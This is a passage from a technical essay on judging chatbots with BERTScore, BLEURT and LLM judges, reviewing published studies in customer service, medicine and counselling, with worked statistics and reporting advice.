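Zhu and Tran recommend BERT because RoBERTa gave very high scores even to sentences that seemed completely unrelated. That is a weak reason, because baseline rescaling lowers those scores without changing which chatbot is ahead. On translation, RoBERTa agrees better with human raters than BERT does. But neither study asked people to compare the chatbots, so there is no evidence of which encoder ranks them correctly on these medical answers. Scoring the replies with a second encoder takes minutes and would have shown in 2023 that the order depends on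 the encoder. For BLEURT, a second checkpoint provides the same check.

### One F1, three very different chatbots

A margin that survived both checks could still be useless if people don't share the metric's preference. Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs*, worked with the software company SAP on a chatbot that answers employees' questions about matters such as payslips and leave. They compared three language models in the role of answer writer. Two were OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, which received instructions in a prompt. The third was LongT5, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned on about 86,000 of the company's own questions and answers. They computed BERTScore on 200 answers, and one of the company's experts rated 100 answers from 1 to 5:

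| Measure | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | LongT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| BLEU | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Expert: usability | 3.32 | 4.11 | 2.59 |
| Expert: truthfulness | 4.09 | 4.41 | 3.67 |
| Expert: relevance | 4.31 | 4.67 | 3.46 |

GPT-4, ChatGPT and LongT5 are practically tied on F1. Because of rounding, the gap between 0.91 and 0.90 could be anything from almost 0 to almost 0.02. But the expert rated GPT-4's answers 1.5 points above LongT5's for usability, on a scale that spans only four points. F1 ranks GPT-4 first but doesn't show that LongT5 is much worse than ChatGPT. Precision and BLEU both rank LongT5 first, while the expert ranked it last on every quality. The ratings come from one person, but differences this large are unlikely to be a matter of taste.

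ChatGPT's F1 of 0.90 also looks too low for its precision and recall, because the harmonic mean of 0.88 and 0.96 is 0.92. Averaging F1 over replies can give a lower figure, but 0.90 would require precision and recall to differ widely within single replies. If the true figure is 0.92, ChatGPT would be ahead of GPT-4, and the slight agreement between F1 and the expert would disappear.

### Longer replies

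Length probably accounts for much of the difference between precision and recall here. Afzal and colleagues note that the OpenAI models write longer and more varied sentences, and LongT5 learned to write like the reference answers.

Suppose a reference has 10 tokens and a short reply also has 10, with best matches of 0.95 in both directions. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.95. A second chatbot gives the same answer and adds 20 tokens of detail, such as where to find the form, whose best matches average 0.80. Its precision is

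$$P = \frac{10 \times 0.95 + 20 \times 0.80}{30} = 0.85$$

Recall can hardly fall, since a longer reply offers more possible matches. If recall rises to 0.96, F1 is 0.90. The second chatbot then scores 0.05 lower because it was more helpful, a difference more than ten times the gap between ChatDoctor and ChatGPT.

To see how much of a margin comes from length, one can fit a line to the differences:

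$$d_j = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{n_{Aj}}{n_{Bj}} + e_j$$

Here $n_{Aj}$ and $n_{Bj}$ are the lengths of the two replies to context $j$, and $e_j$ is the residual. The intercept $\alpha$ estimates the margin between replies of equal length. If A's replies are typically twice as long as B's, $\beta$ is −0.02 and A trails by 0.010, then length accounts for −0.014 and A would lead by 0.004 at equal length. This works only if the ratio of lengths varies across contexts. If A's replies are always about twice as long, the regression can't separate the effect of length from other differences between the chatbots.

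Adjusting for length shows only whether the chatbots differ in what they say or mainly in how much they say. The adjusted margin isn't necessarily fairer, since some readers prefer longer replies.

### Fine-tuned models that score above GPT-4.1

The SAP result has a larger and more recent counterpart. Cooray, Sumanathilaka and Raju (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?*, fine-tuned nine small models on artificial conversations between a bank and its customers. They compared them with three commercial models on 36,669 replies. Three people then rated 500 replies from each of eight models from 1 to 5, without seeing which model had written them. These are the overall averages:

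| Model | Type | BERTScore F1 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | Fine-tuned | 0.9137 | 4.07 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Fine-tuned | 0.9121 | 4.15 |
| Phi-4-Mini | Fine-tuned | 0.9107 | 4.06 |
| Virtuoso-Large | Commercial | 0.9011 | 4.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | Commercial | 0.8994 | 4.63 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Commercial | 0.8942 | 4.19 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Fine-tuned | 0.8830 | 2.71 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Fine-tuned | 0.8752 | 2.69 |

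The raters liked GPT-4.1 best, but its F1 is 0.014 below Qwen-3-4B's, a gap too large to be noise with more than 36,000 replies. Cooray and colleagues trained the small models on 128,335 examples from the same source as the test set, and they explain that these models score higher mainly because their replies are closer in style to the references.

GPT-4.1 had also rewritten the reference replies to make them clearer and more natural. Training on thousands of replies in the house style evidently gave the small models a bigger advantage than any GPT-4.1 gained from this rewriting. ChatDoctor and LongT5 probably benefited from their training in the same way. When only one of two chatbots has trained on data like the references, a small lead for that chatbot is weak evidence that its replies are better.

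### Physicians and BERTScore on the same answers

Similar disagreements arise when the two chatbots share a language model. In *Integrating UMLS Knowledge into Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering*, Yang, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT-3.5 definitions and relations from a large database of medical terms before it answered. On 104 consumer health questions, plain ChatGPT had a BERTScore F1 of 0.8314, and the two versions with the database had 0.8279 and 0.8269. If the differences varied from answer to answer as much as in the ChatDoctor comparison, the smaller gap would be about two standard errors, which is borderline significant.

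Several resident physicians then compared plain ChatGPT with the database version on 20 of the questions, without knowing which was which. They judged the database version more factual on 40% of the questions, equally factual on 30% and less factual on 30%. They judged it more complete on 55%. It also had a small lead on relevance, while plain ChatGPT had a small lead on readability.

The physicians' ratings lean the opposite way from BERTScore, but the evidence is statistically weak. On factuality, 40% against 30% of 20 questions is eight wins against six, which is well within the range of chance. Yang and colleagues call for more questions and more physicians, and they note that no medical expert had revised the reference answers. Neither their study nor a lead of 0.004 on 104 questions can settle whether the database helps.

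In *When Metrics Disagree* (2026), a study of clinical dialogue, fine-tuning a Llama model raised its BLEU score from 0.0033 to 0.0216. ChatGPT-4's assessment of the replies differed so much from the similarity scores that the researchers propose bringing in medical experts.

### How large a gap has to be before people agree

Translation researchers have studied this question with far more data. Mathur and colleagues took 1,362 pairs of translation systems from the 2019 WMT competition and checked whether a difference in a metric went with a difference in human ratings. On BLEU's 100-point scale:

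- When the BLEU difference was not significant, people still judged one system better in half of the pairs.
- When it was significant but below 3 points, people found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs.
- When it was between 3 and 5 points, people found no significant difference in about a quarter.

Most published papers reported improvements of 1 to 2 BLEU points, which matched a real improvement only about half the time. YiSi-1, which compares contextual embeddings much as BERTScore does, and ESIM, a trained metric built on BERT, made fewer errors. But Mathur and colleagues doubted that any cut-off would work well even for these metrics, because one strict enough to exclude empty improvements would also reject many good ideas, while a more lenient one would accept nearly everything.

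They also found that, for each metric, the other four were also wrong in more than half of the cases it got wrong. Agreement between two reference-based metrics on a winner is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions. This applies to BERTScore and BLEURT too, since both reward closeness to the same reference.

Another of their findings explains why a metric can seem trustworthy and still fail on close comparisons. One or two very bad systems can produce a high correlation by themselves, because nearly any metric notices them. To find such outliers, Mathur and colleagues subtract the median human score from each system's score and divide by

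$$\text{MAD} = 1.483 \times \text{median}\,\big|s - \text{median}(s)\big|$$

where $s$ stands for the systems' human scores. They drop systems for which the result is beyond ±2.5. For English to German, removing two outliers lowered BLEU's correlation with the ratings from 0.97 to 0.81.

The effect is even stronger in the customer-service data. Across all eight models in the table above, BERTScore F1 correlates with the human ratings at 0.75. SmolLM3 and Gemma are outliers by the rule of Mathur and colleagues, at −3.7 and −3.8, and without them the correlation across the other six models is −0.61. Six models are too few to say that BERTScore is reliably wrong about good chatbots. But the 0.75 came entirely from the gap between the two bad models and the rest, which a person could have found by reading a few replies.

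Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, measured how often metrics give the higher score to the translation system that people prefer, using what they believed was the largest published collection of human judgements. They conclude that relying on BLEU alone held back better models and led to bad deployment decisions.

In 2024, *Navigating the Metrics Maze* linked the size of a score gap to the chance that human rankings agree with it. Typical gaps differ greatly in size between metrics. One version of COMET produced gaps about five times as large as BLEU's, and another produced gaps a fifth as large. A rule such as "a difference of 0.01 matters" therefore can't carry over from one metric to another.

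### What this implies for chatbots

A simple model shows roughly what to expect in dialogue. Take all pairs of chatbots one might compare, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the metric's margins across those pairs. Suppose that metric margins and human margins both follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of $\rho$, which equals the system-level correlation. If the metric shows a margin of $\bar{d}$, the probability that people prefer the same chatbot is

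$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}} \cdot \frac{\bar{d}}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For three system-level correlations, this gives:

| Margin, as a multiple of $s$ | $\rho = 0.30$ | $\rho = 0.67$ | $\rho = 0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53% | 57% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 67% | 85% |
| 1 | 62% | 82% | 98% |
| 2 | 74% | 96% | over 99% |

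The middle column uses BERTScore's system-level correlation on the DSTC6 Twitter data, which is very uncertain because it is based on only eleven chatbots. Among the eight customer-service models, $s$ is about 0.02 for BERTScore F1. A margin of 0.004 would be a fifth of that, and people would agree with the ranking 57% of the time, barely better than chance. More test conversations wouldn't raise that percentage, because the formula already assumes no sampling noise.

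The metrics would rank chatbots of similar quality less accurately than the table suggests, because their correlation with human ratings tends to fall when weak systems are removed. The metrics probably also work less well for dialogue than for translation, because people who rate chat replies care less about closeness to the reference. A score gap that would be convincing in translation may therefore be far too small in chat.

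### Both metrics on doctor–patient dialogue

Arias-Duart, Martin-Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering*, report BERTScore and BLEURT for twelve open language models on a range of medical tasks. One task uses real conversations between patients and doctors. The table shows six of the models, along with scores from Prometheus, a language model that other researchers trained to grade answers by written criteria:

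| Model | BERTScore | BLEURT | Prometheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.841 ± 0.001 | −0.762 ± 0.024 | 0.187 ± 0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.835 ± 0.001 | −0.875 ± 0.014 | 0.342 ± 0.016 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 0.834 ± 0.001 | −0.887 ± 0.019 | 0.213 ± 0.016 |
| BioMistral | 0.833 ± 0.001 | −0.898 ± 0.012 | 0.330 ± 0.016 |
| JSL-MedLlama-3-8B | 0.832 ± 0.001 | −0.875 ± 0.015 | 0.298 ± 0.017 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.824 ± 0.001 | −1.013 ± 0.011 | 0.263 ± 0.015 |

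The ± values appear to be standard errors. The negative BLEURT scores suggest a checkpoint older than BLEURT-20.

The four models in the middle are effectively tied. Their average BERTScores differ by at most 0.003, about two standard errors of a difference, and their average BLEURT scores differ by at most 0.023, little more than one standard error. JSL-MedLlama is last of the four on BERTScore but ties for first among them on BLEURT. Mistral-7B is clearly first on both metrics, with a lead of about four standard errors on each, and Llama-3.1-8B is clearly last on both.

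These are unpaired calculations from published averages. A paired analysis of the individual replies could separate the middle four chatbots more sharply, but it can't be done from the averages alone.

Mistral-7B wins on both metrics but ranks last of the six according to Prometheus. On a task about diagnosis and treatment, it again has the highest BERTScore and BLEURT, this time of all twelve models (0.870 and −0.467), but by far the lowest Prometheus score (0.055).

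The standard errors offer a possible explanation. On the diagnosis task, the standard error of the average BLEURT score is 0.022 for Mistral-7B and 0.007 for BioMistral. If their scores vary about equally from reply to reply, Mistral-7B's average covers only about a tenth as many replies. Mistral-7B may have left many questions blank, and the similarity metrics may have skipped the blanks while Prometheus gave them low marks. The models with the next-largest standard errors also tend to have low Prometheus scores, which fits this guess but doesn't prove it. Anyone comparing two chatbots should check that both averages cover the same contexts. Otherwise a paired test is impossible, and a chatbot could raise its average by leaving hard questions blank.

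The study has no human ratings of the replies, so it can't show whether Prometheus or the similarity metrics ranked the models better. When Arias-Duart and colleagues rephrased each model's answers six times without changing the meaning, Prometheus's scores varied the most, followed by those of BLEURT and BERTScore. ROUGE scores varied much less. A small difference between two chatbots on Prometheus, BLEURT or BERTScore could therefore come from phrasing alone.

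In one study, models answered each exam question eleven times, with the usual randomness in word choice. BLEURT and Prometheus scores were the least consistent from run to run. A paired interval computed from one reply per context doesn't include this variation, so rerunning the same two chatbots could change a margin by more than the interval suggests. Generating several replies per context and averaging their scores before taking the differences reduces the problem but takes more computing time.

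## Choosing a metric and reporting the result

BERTScore and BLEURT suit a dialogue task if a good reply has to mean roughly the same thing as the reference. This is true of questions about opening hours, fees or a return policy, but rarely of open conversation. For many tasks in between, the choice depends on what the team wants to learn and whether it can afford human ratings or an LLM judge (a large language model prompted to grade replies).

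### Answers from a fixed source

Customer-service chatbots often answer from a help page or policy document, which determines the facts but not how many of them a reply should include. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore as of limited use for chatbots that look up documents before answering, because there is often no single correct answer.

Even with fairly definite answers, the average score can mislead. Balsamski, Kanclerz and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Versus Metric-Based Evaluation*, put 113 questions from university applicants to five language models and compared the answers with reference answers from experts. Three experts then rated the answers from each model's best-scoring configuration. Their result is a share of the maximum possible rating:

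| Model | BERTScore | LLM judge | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.535 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.598 |
| Bielik | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.598 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.472 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.573 |

GPT-4o had the highest BERTScore although it replied "I don't know" to 62 of the 113 questions. Its average ROUGE score was 0.47. Even if each "I don't know" scored 0.2, the other 51 answers would have to average 0.80, so they were probably near-copies of the references, which raised the average enough to hide the refusals. A team can avoid this by reporting the share of questions the chatbot answered along with its average score on those questions.

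The LLM judge's scores were closest to the experts', but the evidence is a test of whether one set of scores tends to be higher than another. That test doesn't show which metric ranks the answers best, and the judge also put GPT-4o first.

### Checking a new version against an old one

Reference-based scores work well for checking whether an update has changed a chatbot's behaviour, because the old version's reply serves as the reference and the team wants to measure how close the new reply is to it.

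A chatbot may word its reply differently each time, so the check needs a baseline. Suppose a team generates two sets of replies from the old version for the same 300 prompts, and the BERTScore F1 between them averages 0.93. If the new version averages 0.92 against the old one, little has changed. If it averages 0.86, the replies have changed noticeably, but the score doesn't show whether they got better or worse. Reading the 20 lowest-scoring replies will usually show why they changed. Prices, dates and links still need a separate check.

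### Advice, empathy and safety

Sympathy, a question or a practical suggestion can each be a good reply to a person in distress. In *CARE*, Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026) worked with a suicide-prevention chat line and fine-tuned a language model to suggest replies for its counsellors in Hebrew and Arabic. They used BERTScore, ROUGE and BLEU to compare its suggestions with what the counsellors had written. They also classified each reply as reflecting the person's feelings, prompting them to say more, suggesting a next step, or neutral. The model's reply had the same purpose as the counsellor's in 53% of cases in Hebrew and 74% in Arabic.

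Comparing purposes gives credit to a reply that does the same job as the reference in different words. However, it still penalises a good reply with a different purpose, and the classifier learned from labels produced by a language model that was poor at recognising suggestions. Astrin and colleagues acknowledge that text similarity is no substitute for clinical effectiveness.

Users and metrics can disagree about emotional support. Garg, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers*, built Carebot for young people who look after an ill relative or friend. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, on 9,500 conversations written by another language model, GLM 5.2. They scored 500 replies against references from the same source and had two LLM judges compare replies to 54 real messages from caregivers. Finally, 90 young people each chatted with either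 Carebot or the original model:

| Measure | Original model | Carebot |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.535 | 0.576 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.474 | 0.447 |
| Comparisons won, GLM 5.2 as judge | 7 | 39 |
| Comparisons won, DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | 14 | 14 |
| Average user rating out of 10 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Users who found the replies too practical | 13% | 49% |

Carebot scored better than the other chatbot on BERTScore and in GLM 5.2's evaluation, while users rated the two almost equally and found that Carebot gave too little emotional support. The researchers assigned users by time slot, so the two groups weren't fully comparable. But GLM 5.2 had written both Carebot's training data and the references, so its evaluation may partly reflect a bias toward its own style.

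A reply can be close to the reference and still be unsafe. One participant in this study, which recruited in India, reported that the original model answered a disclosure of suicidal thoughts with US and Canadian helplines. Testers should check directly whether a chatbot recognises a crisis and gives a working local number.

### What researchers still report

BERTScore remains common in customer service and counselling. Cooray and colleagues list it among the usual metrics for customer-service chatbots, and criticise studies that rely on automatic metrics alone or on human and LLM judgements alone. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) uses it to score businesses' replies to online reviews. GPT-4 was not used as a judge in that study because it was one of the models being compared. In mental health, Raghavaraju, Giunti and Rieck (2026) used BERTScore to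 compare chatbots' replies with therapists' in *Comparing Chatbot Performance Enhanced with Persistent Homology*. They also used BERTScore F1 to decide when to stop training one model, which favours versions whose replies resemble the references.

BERTScore is inexpensive, runs on a local computer, and allows a rough comparison with earlier studies that used the same settings. Those reasons justify reporting it, but in counselling it is weak evidence of which chatbot helps people more.

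### How well LLM judges agree with people

LLM judges and other reference-free metrics can use the context, so in principle they can give the risotto reply a high score and the steak reply a low one. How closely their scores match human judgments varies widely.

The best results come from tasks with clear criteria. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) compared judges with people who graded spoken replies against written rubrics. *MultiTalk* (2026) did the same for spoken conversations, using 100 samples from five models. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) had people rate 360 conversations between users and coding assistants.

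In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue System Metrics* (2024), Vasselli and Watanabe tested GPT-4 on replies to 100 everyday conversations. They also tested UniEval, a smaller model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and DialogRPT, a model trained on Reddit votes and replies.

Predicting how users rate their own conversations is harder. Conforto-López, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Real Conversations*, used about 13,000 conversations that Alexa users had rated. Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, describe DSTC12, a competition in which entrants predicted students' ratings of their own chats with six chatbots.

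| What people rated | Metric | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken replies, with rubrics | o4 Mini as judge | Kappa 0.87 |
| Spoken conversations | Gemma-4-31B as judge | Spearman 0.845 to 0.898 |
| Coding conversations, naturalness | LLM judge | Weighted kappa 0.70 |
| Coding conversations, coherence | LLM judge | Weighted kappa 0.51 |
| Everyday replies | GPT-4 as judge | Spearman 0.70 |
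| Everyday replies | UniEval, adapted | Spearman 0.49 |
| Everyday replies | DialogRPT | Spearman −0.02 |
| Alexa users' own chats | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge | Pearson 0.225 |
| Alexa users' own chats | Fine-tuned encoder | Pearson 0.325 |
| Alexa users' own chats | Three methods combined | Pearson 0.404 |
| Students' own chats, overall quality | Llama-3-8B as judge | Spearman 0.38 |

These measures aren't interchangeable, and reply quality varies more in some studies than in others. Still, GPT-4's 0.70 is far above BERTScore's typical turn-level correlation of about 0.2. Judges don't always lead by that much. In the DiffScore study, G-Eval was only slightly ahead of BERTScore.

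Part of the gap between the top and bottom rows probably comes from the ratings. A user's rating reflects one person's mood and expectations, while annotators with a rubric answer a narrower question. The judges for users' own chats were also small models, but size doesn't explain the whole gap. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) found correlations of only 0.34 and 0.35 between Claude Opus 4.5 and people when they judged the intentions and style of replies.

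The DSTC12 results are weak, even for a competition limited to models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. Entrants predicted ten qualities, including empathy, trust and curiosity, for 120 conversations. The organisers' own baseline, a prompted Llama-3-8B, scored highest, with an average correlation of 0.168. That average uses absolute values, so a metric that ranked the conversations backwards would score as high as one that ranked them correctly. With the signs included, the baseline averages 0.12 and the two teams 0.06 and 0.09, which reverses the teams' order.

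All the automatic metrics ranked the chatbot Mistral relatively high, but the students ranked it significantly lower. A developer who used any of these metrics to choose among the six chatbots could therefore have picked one that users liked less.

A trained metric can easily look better than it is. In *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) combined several methods and reached an average correlation of 0.50 on their validation data, but only 0.14 on the test data. The correlation for their relevance model fell from 0.79 to −0.10. These drops occurred partly because only one person rated each conversation, and because the range of relevance scores changed from 0–100 in the training data to 1–10 in the test data.

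### The faults and costs of LLM judges

Language model judges can favor whichever reply comes first. Garg and colleagues showed each pair of replies in both orders and counted a verdict only if the judge chose the same reply twice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the first reply 70% of the time in the comparison with Carebot, and the researchers discarded 26 of its 54 verdicts. With only one order, they couldn't have told whether it chose a reply for its content or its position.

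Judges may also favour text in their own style. *Audio MultiChallenge* took the simple precaution of excluding the models under test from judging. The Carebot study shows that this isn't quite enough, because a judge that wrote the training data or the references may also favour one side.

Some judges use only part of the scale. Qwen 2.5 7B mostly gave the Alexa conversations 2 or 3 out of 5 and never gave a 5. Telling judges not to reward longer replies can also have side effects. Garg and colleagues did this and suspect that it hid a real difference, since 18 of Carebot's 45 users found its replies too short or shallow, compared with 9 of 45 for the original model. That gap could be due to chance.

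Vasselli and Watanabe tested how easily they could fool the metrics by spoiling a human reply or replacing it. The table gives the share of cases in which the altered reply scored at least as high as the human one:

| Altered reply | DialogRPT | UniEval | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human reply with "agent:" in front | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| The human reply without punctuation | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
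| The human reply with its words jumbled | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| A copy of the previous turn | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

GPT-4's scores agreed best with people's overall. Adding a speaker label fooled UniEval less often than GPT-4, but copying the previous turn fooled UniEval two-thirds of the time. A tie counts as fooling the metric here, and GPT-4's scores are averages of a few ratings, so many of its failures may be ties that do little harm. These results are for 2024 models, so a team should run the same checks on its current judge.

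Cost and privacy can limit the choice of metric. Comparing five chatbots in pairs on 1,000 contexts, in both orders, takes 20,000 judge calls, while BLEURT-20 needs only minutes on a GPU. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* used a 3-billion-parameter model as its judge during training because Claude Opus 4.5 was too expensive. Privacy can rule out the strongest judges. For example, Astrin and colleagues could only use models that ran on their own computers because their data came from people in crisis.

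### Reporting both metrics

Reporting both BERTScore and BLEURT can expose a problem that one of them misses. Before building Carebot, Garg and colleagues fine-tuned several models on counselling conversations. For GPT-oss 20B, fine-tuning raised BERTScore from 0.472 to 0.494 but lowered BLEURT from 0.424 to 0.343. The researchers read replies from this and two other fine-tuned models and found them unresponsive, incoherent or at times inappropriate. But BLEURT does not reliably detect such problems. It barely changed for the fine-tuned Qwen 3 (0.467 to 0.464), whose replies had the same faults.

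A second metric also gives researchers another chance to find a favourable result. Carebot scored higher on three of the five reference-based metrics in the study, but two of those three, BLEU and ROUGE-L, both count shared wording. A tally like this depends on which metrics the researchers include. It is better to name one main metric before seeing any scores and to report the others regardless of the results.

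### Why a plain average is misleading

Averaging BERTScore and BLEURT is convenient, but the metric whose scores vary more between chatbots influences the average more. Across the ten models in the Carebot selection experiment, the standard deviation of the models' average scores is 0.020 for BERTScore and 0.041 for BLEURT. A plain average of the two metrics correlates at 0.94 with BLEURT and 0.72 with BERTScore, so it mostly reflects BLEURT. A large part of BLEURT's spread comes from the fine-tuned GPT-oss.

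Rescaling BERTScore can even change which chatbot has the higher average. Garg and colleagues don't say whether their BERTScore values are rescaled. Suppose that they are, with a baseline of 0.83, which is typical of RoBERTa-large. Reversing the rescaling gives the raw scores:

| | BERTScore as published | Raw BERTScore | BLEURT | Average using published | Average using raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
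| Original model | 0.535 | 0.921 | 0.474 | **0.504** | **0.697** |
| Carebot | 0.576 | 0.928 | 0.447 | **0.511** | **0.687** |

Carebot has the higher average of BERTScore and BLEURT if we use the published BERTScore, but the lower one if we use the raw BERTScore. It trails by 0.027 on BLEURT. Its lead on the published BERTScore is 0.041, which is enough to make up for that, but its lead on the raw BERTScore is only 0.007.

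Standardising the scores first gives the two metrics equal influence. For each metric, one subtracts the mean across chatbots and divides by the standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s}$$

Averaging standardised scores makes the result depend on which chatbots are in the comparison, and adding a very bad one can change the order of the others. Standardising is useless with only two chatbots, because whenever the metrics disagree on which is better, the two chatbots' averages are equal, regardless of the size of each margin. Reporting each metric's margin separately, with its interval, is more informative than any average.

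### What to state in the report

Someone else should be able to recompute the scores and see how far to trust them. The entries below are invented:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scores | BERTScore precision, recall and F1; BLEURT |
| Encoder and layer, or checkpoint | RoBERTa-large, layer 17; BLEURT-20 |
| Software | Version numbers of the metric's package and of the library that supplies the encoder |
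| Rescaling | On, with the package's published baseline |
| Weighting | No idf |
| Truncation | 510 tokens per text for BERTScore, 509 for both texts together for BLEURT; 2% and 6% of pairs cut |
| References | Two per context, by support staff; highest score kept |
| Sample | 1,000 contexts from 200 conversations, one reply each |
| Margin | 0.010 in F1, 95% interval 0.004 to 0.016, bootstrap over conversations |
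| Human ratings | 150 random contexts, three raters who didn't know which chatbot wrote which reply |

Published papers often leave out several of these. Garg and colleagues name their BLEURT checkpoint but not BERTScore's encoder or layer, so their 0.576 could be a raw score from BERT or a rescaled one from RoBERTa. Astrin and colleagues scored Hebrew and Arabic replies, where the choice of encoder matters a lot, but they don't name one in their evaluation section. The official BERTScore package can output a line of text listing the encoder, layer, weighting and software versions, which takes seconds to copy into the paper. If privacy allows, publishing the replies and references is even better, because others can then score them with a different encoder.

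The human-rated part needs enough replies to settle the question. If people choose between two chatbots' replies on $n$ contexts, the 95% interval for the share preferring one of them is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If people prefer one chatbot's replies in 62% of 150 contexts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 70%, which is enough to conclude that people prefer that chatbot. A share of 55% would need nearly 400 contexts to support the same conclusion. The same ratings can also test an LLM judge. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* took the pairs of systems that people rated significantly differently and counted how often its judge ranked them in the same order. The judge agreed with people on every pair for naturalness and on 84.3% of pairs for coherence.

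The choice of raters also matters. In the Carebot study, expert reviewers who didn't know which model had written each reply clearly preferred the fine-tuned replies and found them warmer, but the young people who talked to the two chatbots gave them nearly the same rating. For a chatbot that offers advice or support, at least some raters should be people who have used it for their own problems.
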